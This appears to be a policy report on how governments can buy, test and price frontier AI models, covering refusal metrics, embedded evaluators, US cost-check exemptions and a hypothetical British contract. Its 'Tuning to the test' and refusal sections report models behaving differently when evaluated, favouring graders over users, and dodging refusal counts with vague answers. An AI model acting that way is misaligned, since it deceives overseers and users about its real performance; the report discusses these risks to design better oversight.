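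Many changes to an AI system are improvements, including security fixes, so banning them would lock in known faults. The agency needs to know about each change and test it before relying on it. This already happens in part on classified networks, where the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. But OpenAI controls the filters around its own models there, and if it can adjust them without new approval, a model could pass its test and then start refusing work it used to do. A useful notice requirement would therefore cover filters, instructions and reasoning settings as well as the model.

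Officials can also test the model themselves by running the same tasks every month. A test of 1,000 tasks costs $200 if each task uses 20,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10. With that many tasks, a drop in the success rate from 90% to 86% would probably not be due to chance. Marking is the expensive part if people have to do it, because 1,000 answers at ten minutes each take 167 hours. An agency might therefore have people mark a sample each month and the full set only when the model changes.

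Agency staff who find a fault in a closed model cannot retrain it, just as F-35 mechanics cannot fix serious corrosion without the contractor. The quickest remedy is usually to return to the previous version while the developer works on the new one. The agency can do this only if the contract requires the developer to keep the old version running, which costs the developer money because it must reserve chips for a model that its other customers have stopped using.

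### Tuning to the test

A supplier that knows the test can prepare for it without improving the product. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI developer could similarly train a model on the test questions or give it extra computation on test day.

Test questions are hard to keep secret, because a model running on the developer's machines receives every one. After one round, the developer may have the whole test in its logs. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements allow officials to give the companies test questions for military uses. Those may help developers build better tools, but officials should not use the same questions to decide on payment. An agency can run its test on isolated machines whose logs the developer cannot read, and replace some of the tasks each time. If the model does much better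 on old tasks than on new ones of the same difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked.

The model may also behave differently when tested, even if nobody at the company intends it to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that joint work with OpenAI has shown that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, also reports that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) progresses, models can come to favour their grader's preferences over the user's instructions. A test full of self-contained exam questions would be a poor guide to how such a model treats ordinary work.

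The best protection is to mark the model's answers to real requests. Each month officials could pick a few hundred requests at random from those staff have already sent, so neither the developer nor the model could tell in advance which would count. The scores would vary with the difficulty of the work, so the agency would also need a fixed set of tasks to compare one version of the model with the next.

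### When a refusal is a fault

Some refusals are plainly defects, like those the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered when using Claude in 2025, while others are safeguards the developer added on purpose. A buyer who counts every refusal as a failure is asking the developer to remove the safeguards along with the defects.

The Pentagon appears to have asked for something close to this. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a version of the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI, which the government released in a lawsuit, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the department had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also denied that the clause was in the final contract.

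It is unclear whether the signed agreement contained the clause. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had requested only final documents, and none of those it received were marked as drafts. A separate document shows that both sides signed an expanded version of the agreement on 6 February 2026. A government lawyer confirmed that the signed version included the clause, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, saying the department needed more time to investigate. Since both parties deny agreeing to the clause, it is safest to treat it as evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, not of what OpenAI promised.

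As a performance measure, a low refusal rate has an obvious attraction, because a computer can count refusals. It fails on tangible benefit. Suppose staff send 10,000 requests, of which the contract permits 9,900 and prohibits 100, and the developer then adjusts the model to refuse less:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All requests refused | 300 (3%) | 100 (1%) |
| Permitted requests refused | 240 of 9,900 (2.4%) | 90 of 9,900 (0.9%) |
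| Prohibited requests answered | 40 of 100 (40%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |

The model has improved greatly by the Pentagon's draft measure, which counts refusals, but it now answers almost everything both sides had agreed it should not. It could score even better by giving vague, useless answers instead of openly refusing, because the measure would not count those answers as refusals.

A fairer approach would be to measure the errors in the last two rows separately, pay the supplier for reducing the first, and set a limit on the second. People with security clearance from both sides could judge a sample of disputed refusals. This would not settle which requests the contract should prohibit, the question that split the Pentagon and Anthropic. If the contract allows every lawful use, the list of prohibited requests depends on how the government reads the law. But once the two sides have a list, they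 can test the model against it instead of arguing about what the model is like.

### Assessors inside the developers

In autumn 2026 two developers began letting outside assessors examine their systems from inside the company. The assessors look at safety, such as whether a model deceives its developer, rather than whether a government's service works. These arrangements are still the nearest precedent for a ministry that wants independent testers inside a developer, because their terms show what access a company may accept.

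*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought a significant say over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for such work include time to fix problems before findings are published.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

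METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on the missing evidence, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

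OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo and Transluce have published detailed terms. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's are in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

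| Assessor | Access | What the developer can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, employee-like access | Any non-public information (October assessment) |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable; conversations with employees, unless OpenAI vouches for the content or Apollo establishes it independently |
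| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, a handful of models | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

All three can tell the public when redactions affect their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it.

Sam Altman had pledged "employee-level" access in September. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and thought the four organisations well chosen, but argued that it falls short of that pledge. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

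A ministry should not copy these terms unchanged. The developer invited the assessors, and in Transluce's case it must approve individual staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing and workspace. Goodfire's analysis of models' inner workings is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work. Defence testers answer to the government. A ministry buying AI could likewise insist on choosing its own testers and setting the scope of their work, while letting the developer object to individuals on security grounds.

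Trade secrets are a weaker reason for keeping evidence from the customer than from the public. Officials with security clearance routinely handle suppliers' secrets, and OpenAI has already agreed that the safety committee of its foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings unredacted. A contract could give the ministry's testers the same full report, with penalties for leaking it.

Access also goes out of date, because a developer can replace a model in less than the four months that Apollo's team will spend at OpenAI. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. A ministry would get more from a modest test that its own staff can rerun on every new version than from one deep inspection at the start.

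It is sensible to give a developer time to fix a flaw before the public hears of it, since an enemy could exploit the flaw in the meantime. But officials already relying on the model need to know on the day the flaw is found, so that they can stop using it for the affected work.

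## How suppliers become exempt from cost checks

A developer can agree to tests of its model without any special law, but cost checks on American suppliers rest on statutes and regulations. Congress has exempted more and more kinds of contracts and suppliers from these checks, and most frontier AI developers now qualify for several of the exemptions.

### Competition and commercial sales

A supplier does not have to certify its costs if adequate competition sets the price, which for the Pentagon means at least two responsive and viable bids. The buyer goes without certified cost data and relies on competing bids to hold the price down. This works at the award but less well at renewal, once the agency depends on the winner.

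An agency can receive two bids for the same product. Several cloud companies resell the same developer's model, so two bids for Claude could both start from the price Anthropic charges. The resellers would compete only on their own margins, and Anthropic's price would face no competition.

The exemption for commercial products and services matters more for AI. It covers products "of a type" that the public or private companies ordinarily use, provided the supplier has sold them or offered them for sale. A product still qualifies if the supplier makes only minor changes to it for the government. ChatGPT Enterprise easily qualifies, but a model that its developer has retrained on classified documents is a harder case. The developer could argue that the retrained model does the same job as the public one with different documents, and officials could answer that no private customer can buy it.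 The wording favours the developer, because it only requires a similar product on the private market.

When a supplier is exempt from cost checks, the buyer loses the cost data but can still use the market price as a check. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman argues that buying on commercial terms also makes it hard for the government to secure audit rights, transparency and protection against lock-in, because negotiations start from the supplier's standard terms. Many agencies get AI as an added feature of office software they already license, so they would have to reopen the whole agreement to change the terms for the AI.

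Congress is pushing the Pentagon to buy more commercial products. Under the defence act for the 2026 financial year, a senior Pentagon official must determine in writing that no suitable commercial product exists before the department buys anything else, according to Haynes Boone's *Warfighting Procurement Authorization* (2025). The government is also rewriting its general rules on commercial buying and negotiation. The new rules were still at the proposal stage when the law firm Wiley published *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

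### Small contracts and the TransDigm case

No company has to provide certified cost data for a contract below the threshold, now $10 million. Officials can still ask for uncertified cost figures, but a sole supplier has little reason to provide them. The best-known example of such a supplier is TransDigm, an American company that buys makers of specialised aircraft parts, many of which have no other manufacturer.

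In February 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on a sample of 113 contracts, under which the Defense Logistics Agency and the Army had bought 47 spare parts from TransDigm between January 2015 and January 2017. The auditors treated a profit of up to 15% of cost as reasonable. TransDigm had earned more than that on 46 of the parts, with profits ranging from 17% to 4,451% of cost.

The government paid $26.2 million for those 46 parts, and the auditors counted $16.1 million of it as excess profit. These figures imply that TransDigm spent about $8.8 million on the parts and made roughly twice that in profit.

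The officials had followed the rules. They bought the 46 parts on 112 contracts averaging about $234,000, and suppliers had to provide certified cost data only above $750,000. When officials asked TransDigm for cost information, it refused in 15 cases out of 16. They often compared the quotation with what the government had paid before, which is little help if the earlier price was also too high. They bought some parts through competition, but TransDigm was the only manufacturer of most of these, so it could set the price every bidder started from.

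TransDigm earned only 11% on the remaining part, under a contract worth about $3.5 million. That contract was large enough to require certified data, but it would fall below today's threshold.

TransDigm repaid the $16.1 million in May 2019, after a hearing in the House of Representatives, though like Ferranti it had no legal duty to. In December 2021 a second audit found at least $20.8 million of excess profit on 105 parts. The company objected to the 15% benchmark, which no law required it to meet. The benchmark is debatable, but a price of 45 times cost would be unreasonable under any plausible one.

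Congress had already changed the law in December 2017, after the purchases in the first audit but before the auditors reported. Under the defence act for 2018, suppliers must submit uncertified data when a contracting officer asks for them, as the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* notice on cost data explains. The same section of the act raised the threshold for certified data to $2 million. Officials can now turn down a supplier that refuses to provide data, but they will rarely want to when aircraft are grounded and only one supplier sells the parts.

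An agency that buys AI in batches could have the same problem. If officials price each order separately, the agency could spend $36 million a year on four $9 million orders without getting any certified data. It would still be better placed than the buyers of TransDigm's parts as long as the developer sells a similar model to the public at a published price.

### Other transaction agreements

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI developers are exempt from these rules for a more basic reason. They are other transaction agreements, which in law are not procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Rules written for procurement contracts, including the requirement for certified cost or pricing data, the cost principles and the Cost Accounting Standards, therefore apply only if the two sides write them into the agreement.

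The law limits when the Pentagon can use such an agreement for a prototype. Usually, a nontraditional defense contractor must take a significant part in the work, but an agreement can also qualify in other ways, such as the suppliers paying at least a third of the cost. The Pentagon can then order production without a new competition only if it chose the company competitively and the company completed the prototype successfully.

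Congress kept one check on the money, normally requiring any prototype agreement that provides for payments of more than $5 million to let the GAO examine the supplier's records. This requirement does not apply to a company that has given no government body audit access under any other agreement in the previous year. A developer that otherwise sells only on commercial terms could well be exempt.

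The 2026 act also widened a similar route for ordinary contracts. In a commercial solutions opening, the Pentagon describes a problem and invites companies to propose products that solve it. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), the Pentagon can now follow any commercial purchase made this way with a sole-source production contract. Previously, the product had to be innovative. A company that wins the initial competition can therefore supply the product for years without competing again, though officials must still justify the sole-source award.

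### Section 1826

Other transactions cover research, prototypes and follow-on production. A Pentagon contract only to run a model year after year might not qualify as one. The developer would then have had to certify its costs unless the contract was competed, small or for a commercial product. Section 1826 of the 2026 act, which took effect when the president signed the act on 18 December 2025, lets nontraditional defense contractors avoid certification without meeting any of those conditions.

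The section exempts whatever these companies provide under Pentagon contracts, subcontracts and agreements, at any value, from three sets of rules:

- **Certified cost or pricing data.** The buyer gets no certificate, and so has no claim for defective pricing if the supplier's figures were wrong.
- **The cost principles in Part 31 of the FAR.** The buyer loses the standard list of costs it will not pay.
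- **The business-system rules.** These set standards for a contractor's accounting, estimating, purchasing and similar systems, and let the Pentagon withhold payments if a system has serious weaknesses.

The Pentagon could already grant some of this relief case by case. Redstone GCI's *2026 NDAA Expands the Benefits of Being a Non-Traditional Defense Contractor* describes the change as a move from discretionary to mandatory exemption. Previously the supplier had to ask for relief, but now an official who wants the checks has to justify them.

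Officials must still use price analysis to decide that an exempt supplier's price is fair and reasonable. The supplier's separate duty to provide uncertified data on request also appears to remain, because Section 1826 does not list it. *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (The Government Contractor, 2026) warns that a company that certifies its costs out of habit is bound by the certificate. Separate statutes ban payment for a few costs, such as alcohol. Dan Ramish, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the Pentagon to write a much shorter set of cost rules around those bans, according to Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules*.

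The gap is largest for cost-plus contracts. Haynes Boone asks how officials will run these contracts without Part 31, and whether costs will still have to be reasonable and allocable. The regulations would no longer stop an AI developer from charging the government for interest on money borrowed to buy chips, or for the loss on a model that a better one had replaced. They also would not require one division of a company to sell computing to another at cost. Officials could write those limits into the contract, but a developer could refuse them.

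The section does not cover civilian agencies. A developer with a large non-commercial Department of Energy contract, for example, would still have to certify its costs unless another exemption applied. Nobody has settled what happens when a Pentagon office places an order under a civilian agency's contract.

### The waiver

The Pentagon can restore any of the three sets of rules for a particular purchase. The head of the contracting activity (the senior official in charge of a buying organisation) or their delegate must determine in writing that this serves the government's interest and explain why. The Pentagon must then notify Congress within 60 days and describe how it first tried to adapt its buying approach to avoid restoring the rules.

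The waiver can be partial, so officials buying a military version of a model could in principle demand certified figures for its computing costs without checking the company's purchasing and property systems. But they would have to persuade a senior official to write to Congress about a single contract while programme managers wait for the model. Crowell & Moring and Ramish both expect waivers to be rare, and the section does not require one even when the supplier has no rival.

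### Which AI developers qualify

A nontraditional defense contractor is an entity that is not working on any Pentagon contract or subcontract under full Cost Accounting Standards coverage, and has not done so for at least a year before the solicitation. All small businesses qualify because the standards do not apply to them. Large companies, including longtime military suppliers, qualify if all their defence work is commercial, competed at a fixed price or otherwise outside full coverage. Ramish cites an estimate by George Mason University's Baroni Center that only 7.5% of the defence industrial base could not qualify. That 7.5% includes the largest weapons makers, so it receives a much larger share of the money.

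An article in The Government Contractor reads "entity" as a single legal company, so each subsidiary in a group has its own status. The two lawyers who wrote it represent contractors, and they acknowledge that the Pentagon could try to count affiliates together in its regulations, which they had not seen by June 2026.

No published source applies this test to the frontier developers. The table is inferred from their public contracts, and classified work could change the answers.

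| Developer | Company whose record counts | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC, which signed the 2025 agreement | Qualifies |
| Google | Google Public Sector, its government subsidiary | Probably qualifies |
| Anthropic | Anthropic itself | Qualifies, though the Pentagon currently keeps Claude out of its systems |
| xAI | xAI if it signs as a separate company, SpaceX if SpaceX signs | Clear for xAI alone, uncertain for SpaceX |
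| Mistral | Mistral itself, as a foreign company | Qualifies |

Before its merger with SpaceX, xAI clearly qualified for the exemption, as a young company with commercial sales and a prototype agreement. The Pentagon's May 2026 announcement named SpaceX as the supplier. If SpaceX signs, the exemption will depend on SpaceX's own contracts. SpaceX is one of the military's main launch companies, but it could still qualify because it won much of its known launch work in competition at fixed prices. One fully covered satellite contract would disqualify the whole company, including its AI business, until a year after the work ended. The group could avoid this by selling Grok through a separate subsidiary.

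Mistral counts as "nontraditional" because foreign companies are never subject to more than two of the Cost Accounting Standards and so cannot come under full coverage. By this reading, a large European weapons maker that has supplied the Pentagon for decades is also permanently "nontraditional". The Government Contractor doubts that Congress intended this but finds little in the text to prevent it.

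A developer could lose its exemption by winning a large contract. Suppose OpenAI's government company took a $120 million sole-source contract for a military model with no commercial equivalent. Section 1826 would free it from certifying its costs but does not mention the Cost Accounting Standards, which would probably apply in full to a contract of that size. The company would then have to certify its costs on later contracts of the same kind. That is sensible, but the company would regain the exemption a year after the work ended, and a sister company that had never held such a contract could bid under the exemption in the meantime.

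The exemption also applies to subcontracts. If a traditional contractor such as Lockheed Martin built a developer's model into a weapon, Lockheed would have to certify its own costs but the developer would not. The same reading could help a company such as TransDigm, which owns dozens of small manufacturers. Each subsidiary without a fully covered contract would be exempt, even on a sole-source order of $50 million.

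### The British exits

In Britain, whether a supplier can avoid the usual cost checks depends on the contract rather than the supplier. The regulations do not cover contracts that are awarded competitively or fall below the threshold. Since 1 April 2024, the ministry and the supplier have been able to price covered contracts using "alternative pricing" methods instead of the profit formula, according to the SSRO's *Guidance on the alternative pricing of contracts* (2026).

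Commercial pricing is the method an AI developer would want. The price follows what the open market pays for similar goods or services, so nobody has to work out allowable costs or a profit rate. The other methods include using rates a supplier has already won in competition, prices regulated by other laws, prices the two sides agreed earlier, and prices that change with volume. Suppliers that use these methods file fewer reports, so the ministry gets less of the cost data it would use to check later prices. But the contract stays within the regulations and the SSRO can still rule on it, which is not true of a commercial purchase in the United States.

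The 2024 reform also allowed the two sides to price parts of one contract by different methods and report on each part separately. A ministry could therefore pay the market price for ordinary inference and apply the profit formula to isolated machines. This creates paperwork for suppliers, who had added 589 such parts to the SSRO's database by July 2026, and the SSRO wants them to report less on each. Although the reform made some contracts easier to price, it also widened the definition of a regulated contract, as Bird & Bird's *The reform of the UK single source contracting regime* notes, which brought others under the rules.

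The planned rise in the threshold from £5 million to £25 million would remove smaller contracts from the regulations altogether. Pollard argued in May 2026 that the regulations deter small, innovative companies and that the change would free nearly all of them. The Ministry of Defence expects 97% of single-source contract value to stay within the rules. The SSRO similarly estimated that the change would have removed 58% of running contracts but only about 2.4% of their value, or £2.5 billion.

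The regulator, the SSRO, objects that the ministry would need another way to make sure it paid a fair price for the excluded contracts, and that small suppliers would lose their own legal right to a fair price. Cost data would also come almost entirely from the largest contractors, so it would be less useful for judging other suppliers' prices. The SSRO asked the ministry to set out pricing principles for the excluded contracts and to keep existing contracts under the rules until they finish. It also suggested lighter reporting for smaller contracts, which would cut the burden but keep the price controls.

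A threshold based on contract value is also a crude way to help small companies. The regulations would stop covering a £20 million contract with OpenAI as well as one with a firm of thirty people. The ministry could exempt small companies directly, as the American rules do.

### Is exemption worth its price?

Supporters of exemption worry mostly about the companies that never bid. A newcomer has to build an accounting system that no private customer wants, and the system costs about the same however much the company sells. If it costs $4 million a year, that is 2% of Pentagon sales for a supplier that sells $200 million and 40% for one that sells $10 million. By keeping companies away, the cost rules can weaken the competition that would make them unnecessary. *New Year, New Rules for Department of War Contractors*, from the consultancy BRG, predicts that AI and software firms in particular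 will find defence work easier to pursue.

Speed matters too, because a better model can appear while auditors are still examining a proposal.

These arguments are good for a small software company. They are weaker for the frontier developers, four of which signed agreements with the Pentagon five months before section 1826 became law. Those companies can also afford the accountants that cost checks require. But because they sell mostly to the public, they can refuse an audit that a shipyard would have to accept. If the government accounts for 1% of a developer's sales, strict cost rules might lead the developer to stop supplying the ministry rather than lower its price. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 was about how the military could use its model, but it showed that a developer will give up defence work over contract terms.

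Before December 2025, Congress had already exempted competed contracts, commercial products and small purchases from the requirement for certified data. The case against section 1826 is that it extends this exemption mainly to large purchases of something with no commercial market, from a supplier with no competitor. Congress wrote the 1962 law for those purchases, and TransDigm's prices are a warning of what a sole supplier may charge when it does not have to show its costs.

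Section 1826 gives developers certainty that the older exemptions do not. Under those exemptions, a developer starting to adapt a model cannot know whether officials will later agree that the result is a commercial product. Officials could provide the same certainty by ruling on commercial status early, while keeping the checks for products that plainly fail the test. The case for relief from Part 31 is stronger, because the cost principles also applied to cost-plus contracts that a company had won in competition, where a rival bid already offered some protection.

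The condition for the exemption also has little to do with the risk, because it is based on the supplier's past contracts rather than on whether the buyer can go elsewhere. An agency that has spent two years building its intelligence work around one model is in a weak position even if the developer has never held a traditional defence contract. The exemption also puts conventional contractors competing for the same work at a disadvantage, as BRG also points out, because they must bear costs that their exempt rival avoids.

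The British approach fits the risk better. Under the planned threshold, a £100 million contract for a military model with no rival and no market price would still be subject to the profit formula and the reporting rules, whoever built the model. If the Pentagon made the same purchase from an exempt developer, the developer would not have to certify its costs unless a senior official signed a waiver.

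## Building a contract with a frontier AI developer

An American agency that wants to check a frontier developer's costs will usually have to write the checks into the agreement, because the developer is exempt from the standard ones. British law provides a ministry with more of these checks. Since 2024, a ministry has also been able to price different parts of one contract by different methods, which suits AI because only some of what it wants from a developer has a market price.

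This section uses a hypothetical two-year single-source contract between a British ministry and a developer. The ministry buys access to an ordinary commercial model, a separate installation of that model on classified networks, custom training on its own documents, and extra capacity for emergencies. No government has published a contract like this one. The example's terms are inferences from the defence rules, and its prices are invented.

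| | General access | Classified installation | Custom training | Emergency capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing method | Commercial price, with a right to change model | Target price, plus a fixed share of training | Cost-plus trial, then a target price with a ceiling | Standing fee, plus an hourly rate when used |
| Cost data owed | None, only the prices similar customers pay | Certified costs of chips, staff and site | The same, plus actual costs of the trial | Discount given to customers who accept interruption |
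| Audit scope | Invoices without names | Leases, machine logs, timesheets | Job logs, timesheets | Sales terms for the reserved chips |
| Performance test | Monthly tasks, log of failed requests | Secret tasks, repeated after each update | Comparison with the public model on unseen tasks | Two surprise drills a year |
| Remedy | Refund, then departure at short notice | Lost incentive, return to the earlier version | Part of the price held back, right to stop after the trial | Return of half a year's fee |

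### General access

The ministry's staff and software agents use 2 trillion tokens a year. At the £4 per million tokens that similar commercial customers pay after discounts, the first year costs £8 million. The ministry budgets £16 million for both years, but it can move to any model the developer sells at that model's commercial price. If the price of the same capability falls 40% by the first anniversary, in line with Zhu's estimate of the yearly fall, the second year costs £4.8 million and the total is £12.8 million.

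Here officials need proof of what the developer's other customers pay rather than of its costs, because those customers can leave if the price is too high.

A developer could keep to the agreed price and still treat the ministry badly, for example by answering its requests last at busy times. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a law that would stop developers discriminating unreasonably between similar customers on price, speed or quality. A ministry can write the same rule into its contract. The paper's main example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool ran on Anthropic's model. Anthropic cut off its access after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. A ministry that reaches a model through a small software firm runs the same risk, so it should require the firm to have a second model ready.

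### The classified installation

The machines on the classified network serve nobody else and cost the same whether they are busy or idle. The ministry therefore pays for the machines and not for tokens. The developer certifies these estimates for the two years:

- £7 million for 200 rented chips, or about 3.5 million chip-hours at £2 each.
- £4 million for eight engineers with security clearance.
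- £3 million for secure rooms, networks and testing.
- £1 million towards a training run that cost £1 billion, because the installation will handle about 0.1% of the model's tokens.

The government's share of training costs is based on how much it uses the model, which is the fairest starting point among the methods compared earlier. This share is a fixed sum that also covers any replacement model during the two years, so the developer cannot charge for training again when it releases a new version.

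The British baseline profit rate of 9.10% adds £1.365 million to the £15 million of costs, for a price of £16.365 million. The developer rents its chips, so the adjustment for capital is too small to matter. The developer can also earn an incentive of up to two percentage points, or £0.3 million, which rises gradually with its score on the ministry's secret tasks.

The other £14 million is a target cost, and the two sides split any overrun or saving equally. A fixed price would give the developer more reason to pad its estimate, while a cost-plus contract would give it little reason to look for cheaper chips.

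The certified data protect the ministry if those chips turn out to cost £2 million less. A developer that finds a cheaper lease after agreeing the price has earned its half of the saving, so the ministry pays £1 million less. If the developer had already signed the cheaper lease and did not disclose it, the ministry should recover the full £2 million plus the profit on it, about £2.18 million in total. The contract has to state both rules, and the auditor needs the date on the lease to know which one applies.

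The ministry also has to plan for a developer that fails, leaves the market or refuses to continue. In *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Di Cooke recommends several contract terms for this. A neutral third party would hold the model's weights (its trained parameters), training data and settings. The contract would name a successor, give the ministry rights to step in, and set a minimum notice period before the developer could withdraw or change the service. The developer would also have to supply the tools and documents needed to run the model elsewhere.

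Developers will resist handing over weights, which are their most valuable secret. For a two-year contract, a narrower right may be enough. The ministry could keep running the installed version on the isolated machines for a year after the contract ends, at the same cost per chip-hour but without new versions. That would cover the roughly seven months the Pentagon needed to move its classified work off Claude.

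Cooke also suggests faster approval for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data for the same task, and full approval for larger changes, such as a new architecture or use. Here the ministry would rerun its secret tasks after either kind of change, but repeat the full security review only after a larger one.

### Custom training

Neither side knows what training the model on the ministry's documents will cost until the developer has tried it. The ministry therefore buys a small trial on a cost-plus basis. The estimated cost is £1 million, and the fee is fixed at £68,300, which is 6.83% of the estimate, the British starting rate for such work. If the trial disappoints, the ministry stops there.

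If the trial succeeds, the two sides use its recorded chip-hours and staff time to set a target for the main run. For example, the target might be £5 million, with £455,000 of profit, an equal split of overruns and a ceiling price of £6 million. The ministry pays the whole cost, because no other customer needs the result.

The ministry holds back £0.5 million until the adapted model beats the public model on tasks the developer has not seen. Without that comparison, it might pay for training that adds nothing, because newer public models may handle the documents just as well.

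Adapted models go out of date quickly. Cooke wants contracts to set out what should prompt retraining, such as falling scores or reports of errors from users, and to name the person who decides when to retrain. It would also help to agree the price of repeating the adaptation on the developer's next model while the ministry can still decline. The contract should give the ministry the training data and the adapted parameters, and bar the developer from using either in its other products.

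### Capacity for emergencies

In a crisis the ministry may need far more computing within hours. Keeping 500 chips idle for two years would cost about £17.5 million at £2 an hour per chip. It would be cheaper for the developer to rent those chips to customers who accept interruption in return for a lower price, and for the ministry to cover the discount. If the discount is 10%, the ministry pays a standing fee of £876,000 a year, or about £1.75 million over the contract. When it calls on the chips, it pays £2.50 an hour for each.

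This works only for jobs that can run on commercial machines, because outside customers cannot share chips cleared for secret work. For secret jobs, the ministry would have to use spare time on its own installation or pay for idle machines.

A developer can easily sell a promise of capacity that is hard to check, so the ministry holds two surprise drills a year. If the chips are not running the ministry's work within 24 hours, the developer returns half a year's fee, £438,000. A refund would be little help in a real emergency, so the main purpose of the drills is to expose a false promise beforehand.

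### The bill after two years

Suppose the chips for the installation do cost £2 million less than the target, because of a lease the developer found later. The developer earns two-thirds of its incentive. The custom training run costs £5.8 million, £0.8 million over its target. The ministry uses the emergency chips for ten days, which costs £0.3 million, and the developer fails one drill.

| | Price at signing (£m) | Final price (£m) |
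|---|---|---|
| General access | 16.00 | 12.80 |
| Classified installation | 16.37 | 15.57 |
| Custom training | 6.52 | 6.92 |
| Emergency capacity | 1.75 | 1.61 |
| Total | 40.64 | 36.90 |

The developer makes a profit of about £2.7 million on the installation and custom training together, or 13.6% of their cost. Most of the ministry's £3.7 million saving comes from the right to change model, which needed no audit. The cost data mattered earlier, when the price was set. If the developer had padded its £21 million of estimates by a fifth and nobody had noticed, the price at signing would have been about £4.6 million higher.

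A single contract would keep the work under the single-source regulations, whereas four separate contracts would each be too small for the regulations to apply under the planned British threshold of £25 million. But a single contract also ties the ministry more closely to one supplier. The contract should therefore let the ministry end each part separately, and should leave out any part that another developer would do better, the obvious candidate being general access.

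An American agency could use the same structure, but it would have to negotiate more of it. Section 1826 exempts the developer from certifying its costs unless a senior official signs a waiver. The agency would need to write into the contract its own list of costs it will not pay and a right to repayment if the developer's figures were wrong. Under an other transaction agreement, it should also add a disputes procedure. Tillipman points out that the Contract Disputes Act, which governs ordinary procurement disputes, does not cover these agreements.

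### Why a developer would sign

Fortune put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). The Pentagon's 2025 agreements have a ceiling of $200 million over two years, so OpenAI would earn at most about 0.2% of its annual revenue from its agreement. Lockheed Martin gets 92.5% of its revenue from government contracts, according to Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. OpenAI, unlike Lockheed, can therefore give up its Pentagon contract rather than accept an audit.

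A developer still has reasons to accept the contract described above. Government work can attract other customers who care about security, and experience on classified networks helps when larger contracts become available. The economists Luisa Corrado and Paul Kattuman similarly argue in the Nature article *Frontier-technology markets are too narrow* that public purchases help to decide which firms gain credibility and later opportunities. The contract also places few demands on the developer. It leaves commercial prices alone, limits cost checks to work done only for the ministry, and pays a normal profit on that work.

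If the developer refuses some terms, the ministry should give up cost data before it gives up the right to leave. It can estimate chip costs from public rental prices and accept that it may overpay a little. If it gives up its tests or its right to keep running the model, it will have a much weaker bargaining position at renewal, when the developer can set the price.

### Levers

**Purchase volume** gives a single ministry little bargaining power and a whole government a modest amount. British public bodies awarded 521 AI contracts worth £1.17 billion in 2025, twice the previous year's value, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* American agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI projects between 2022 and 2024, or about $1.9 billion a year. Even if OpenAI had received all of it, a year's spending would equal less than 4% of the company's current revenue,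 and much of the money went to other firms.

**Joint buying** with allies adds volume, but its larger benefit may be shared information. One team of auditors working for ten governments could check that the shares of a training run's cost charged to each government add up to no more than the total. The developer would also face one audit instead of ten.

The F-35 shows the danger of buying together, because the American services and their foreign partners had to share one readiness target, and it was low. Allies buying AI would do better to agree on common prices, audit rights and exit terms, and let each country choose its own tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes much further and proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI, which would make the allies part of the supplier.

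Governments have a power that no commercial customer has, because a developer cannot do secret work until the government approves its staff, buildings and models. This power works best before the first contract. Afterwards, the same checks keep rivals out and strengthen the bargaining position of the developer that has already passed them.

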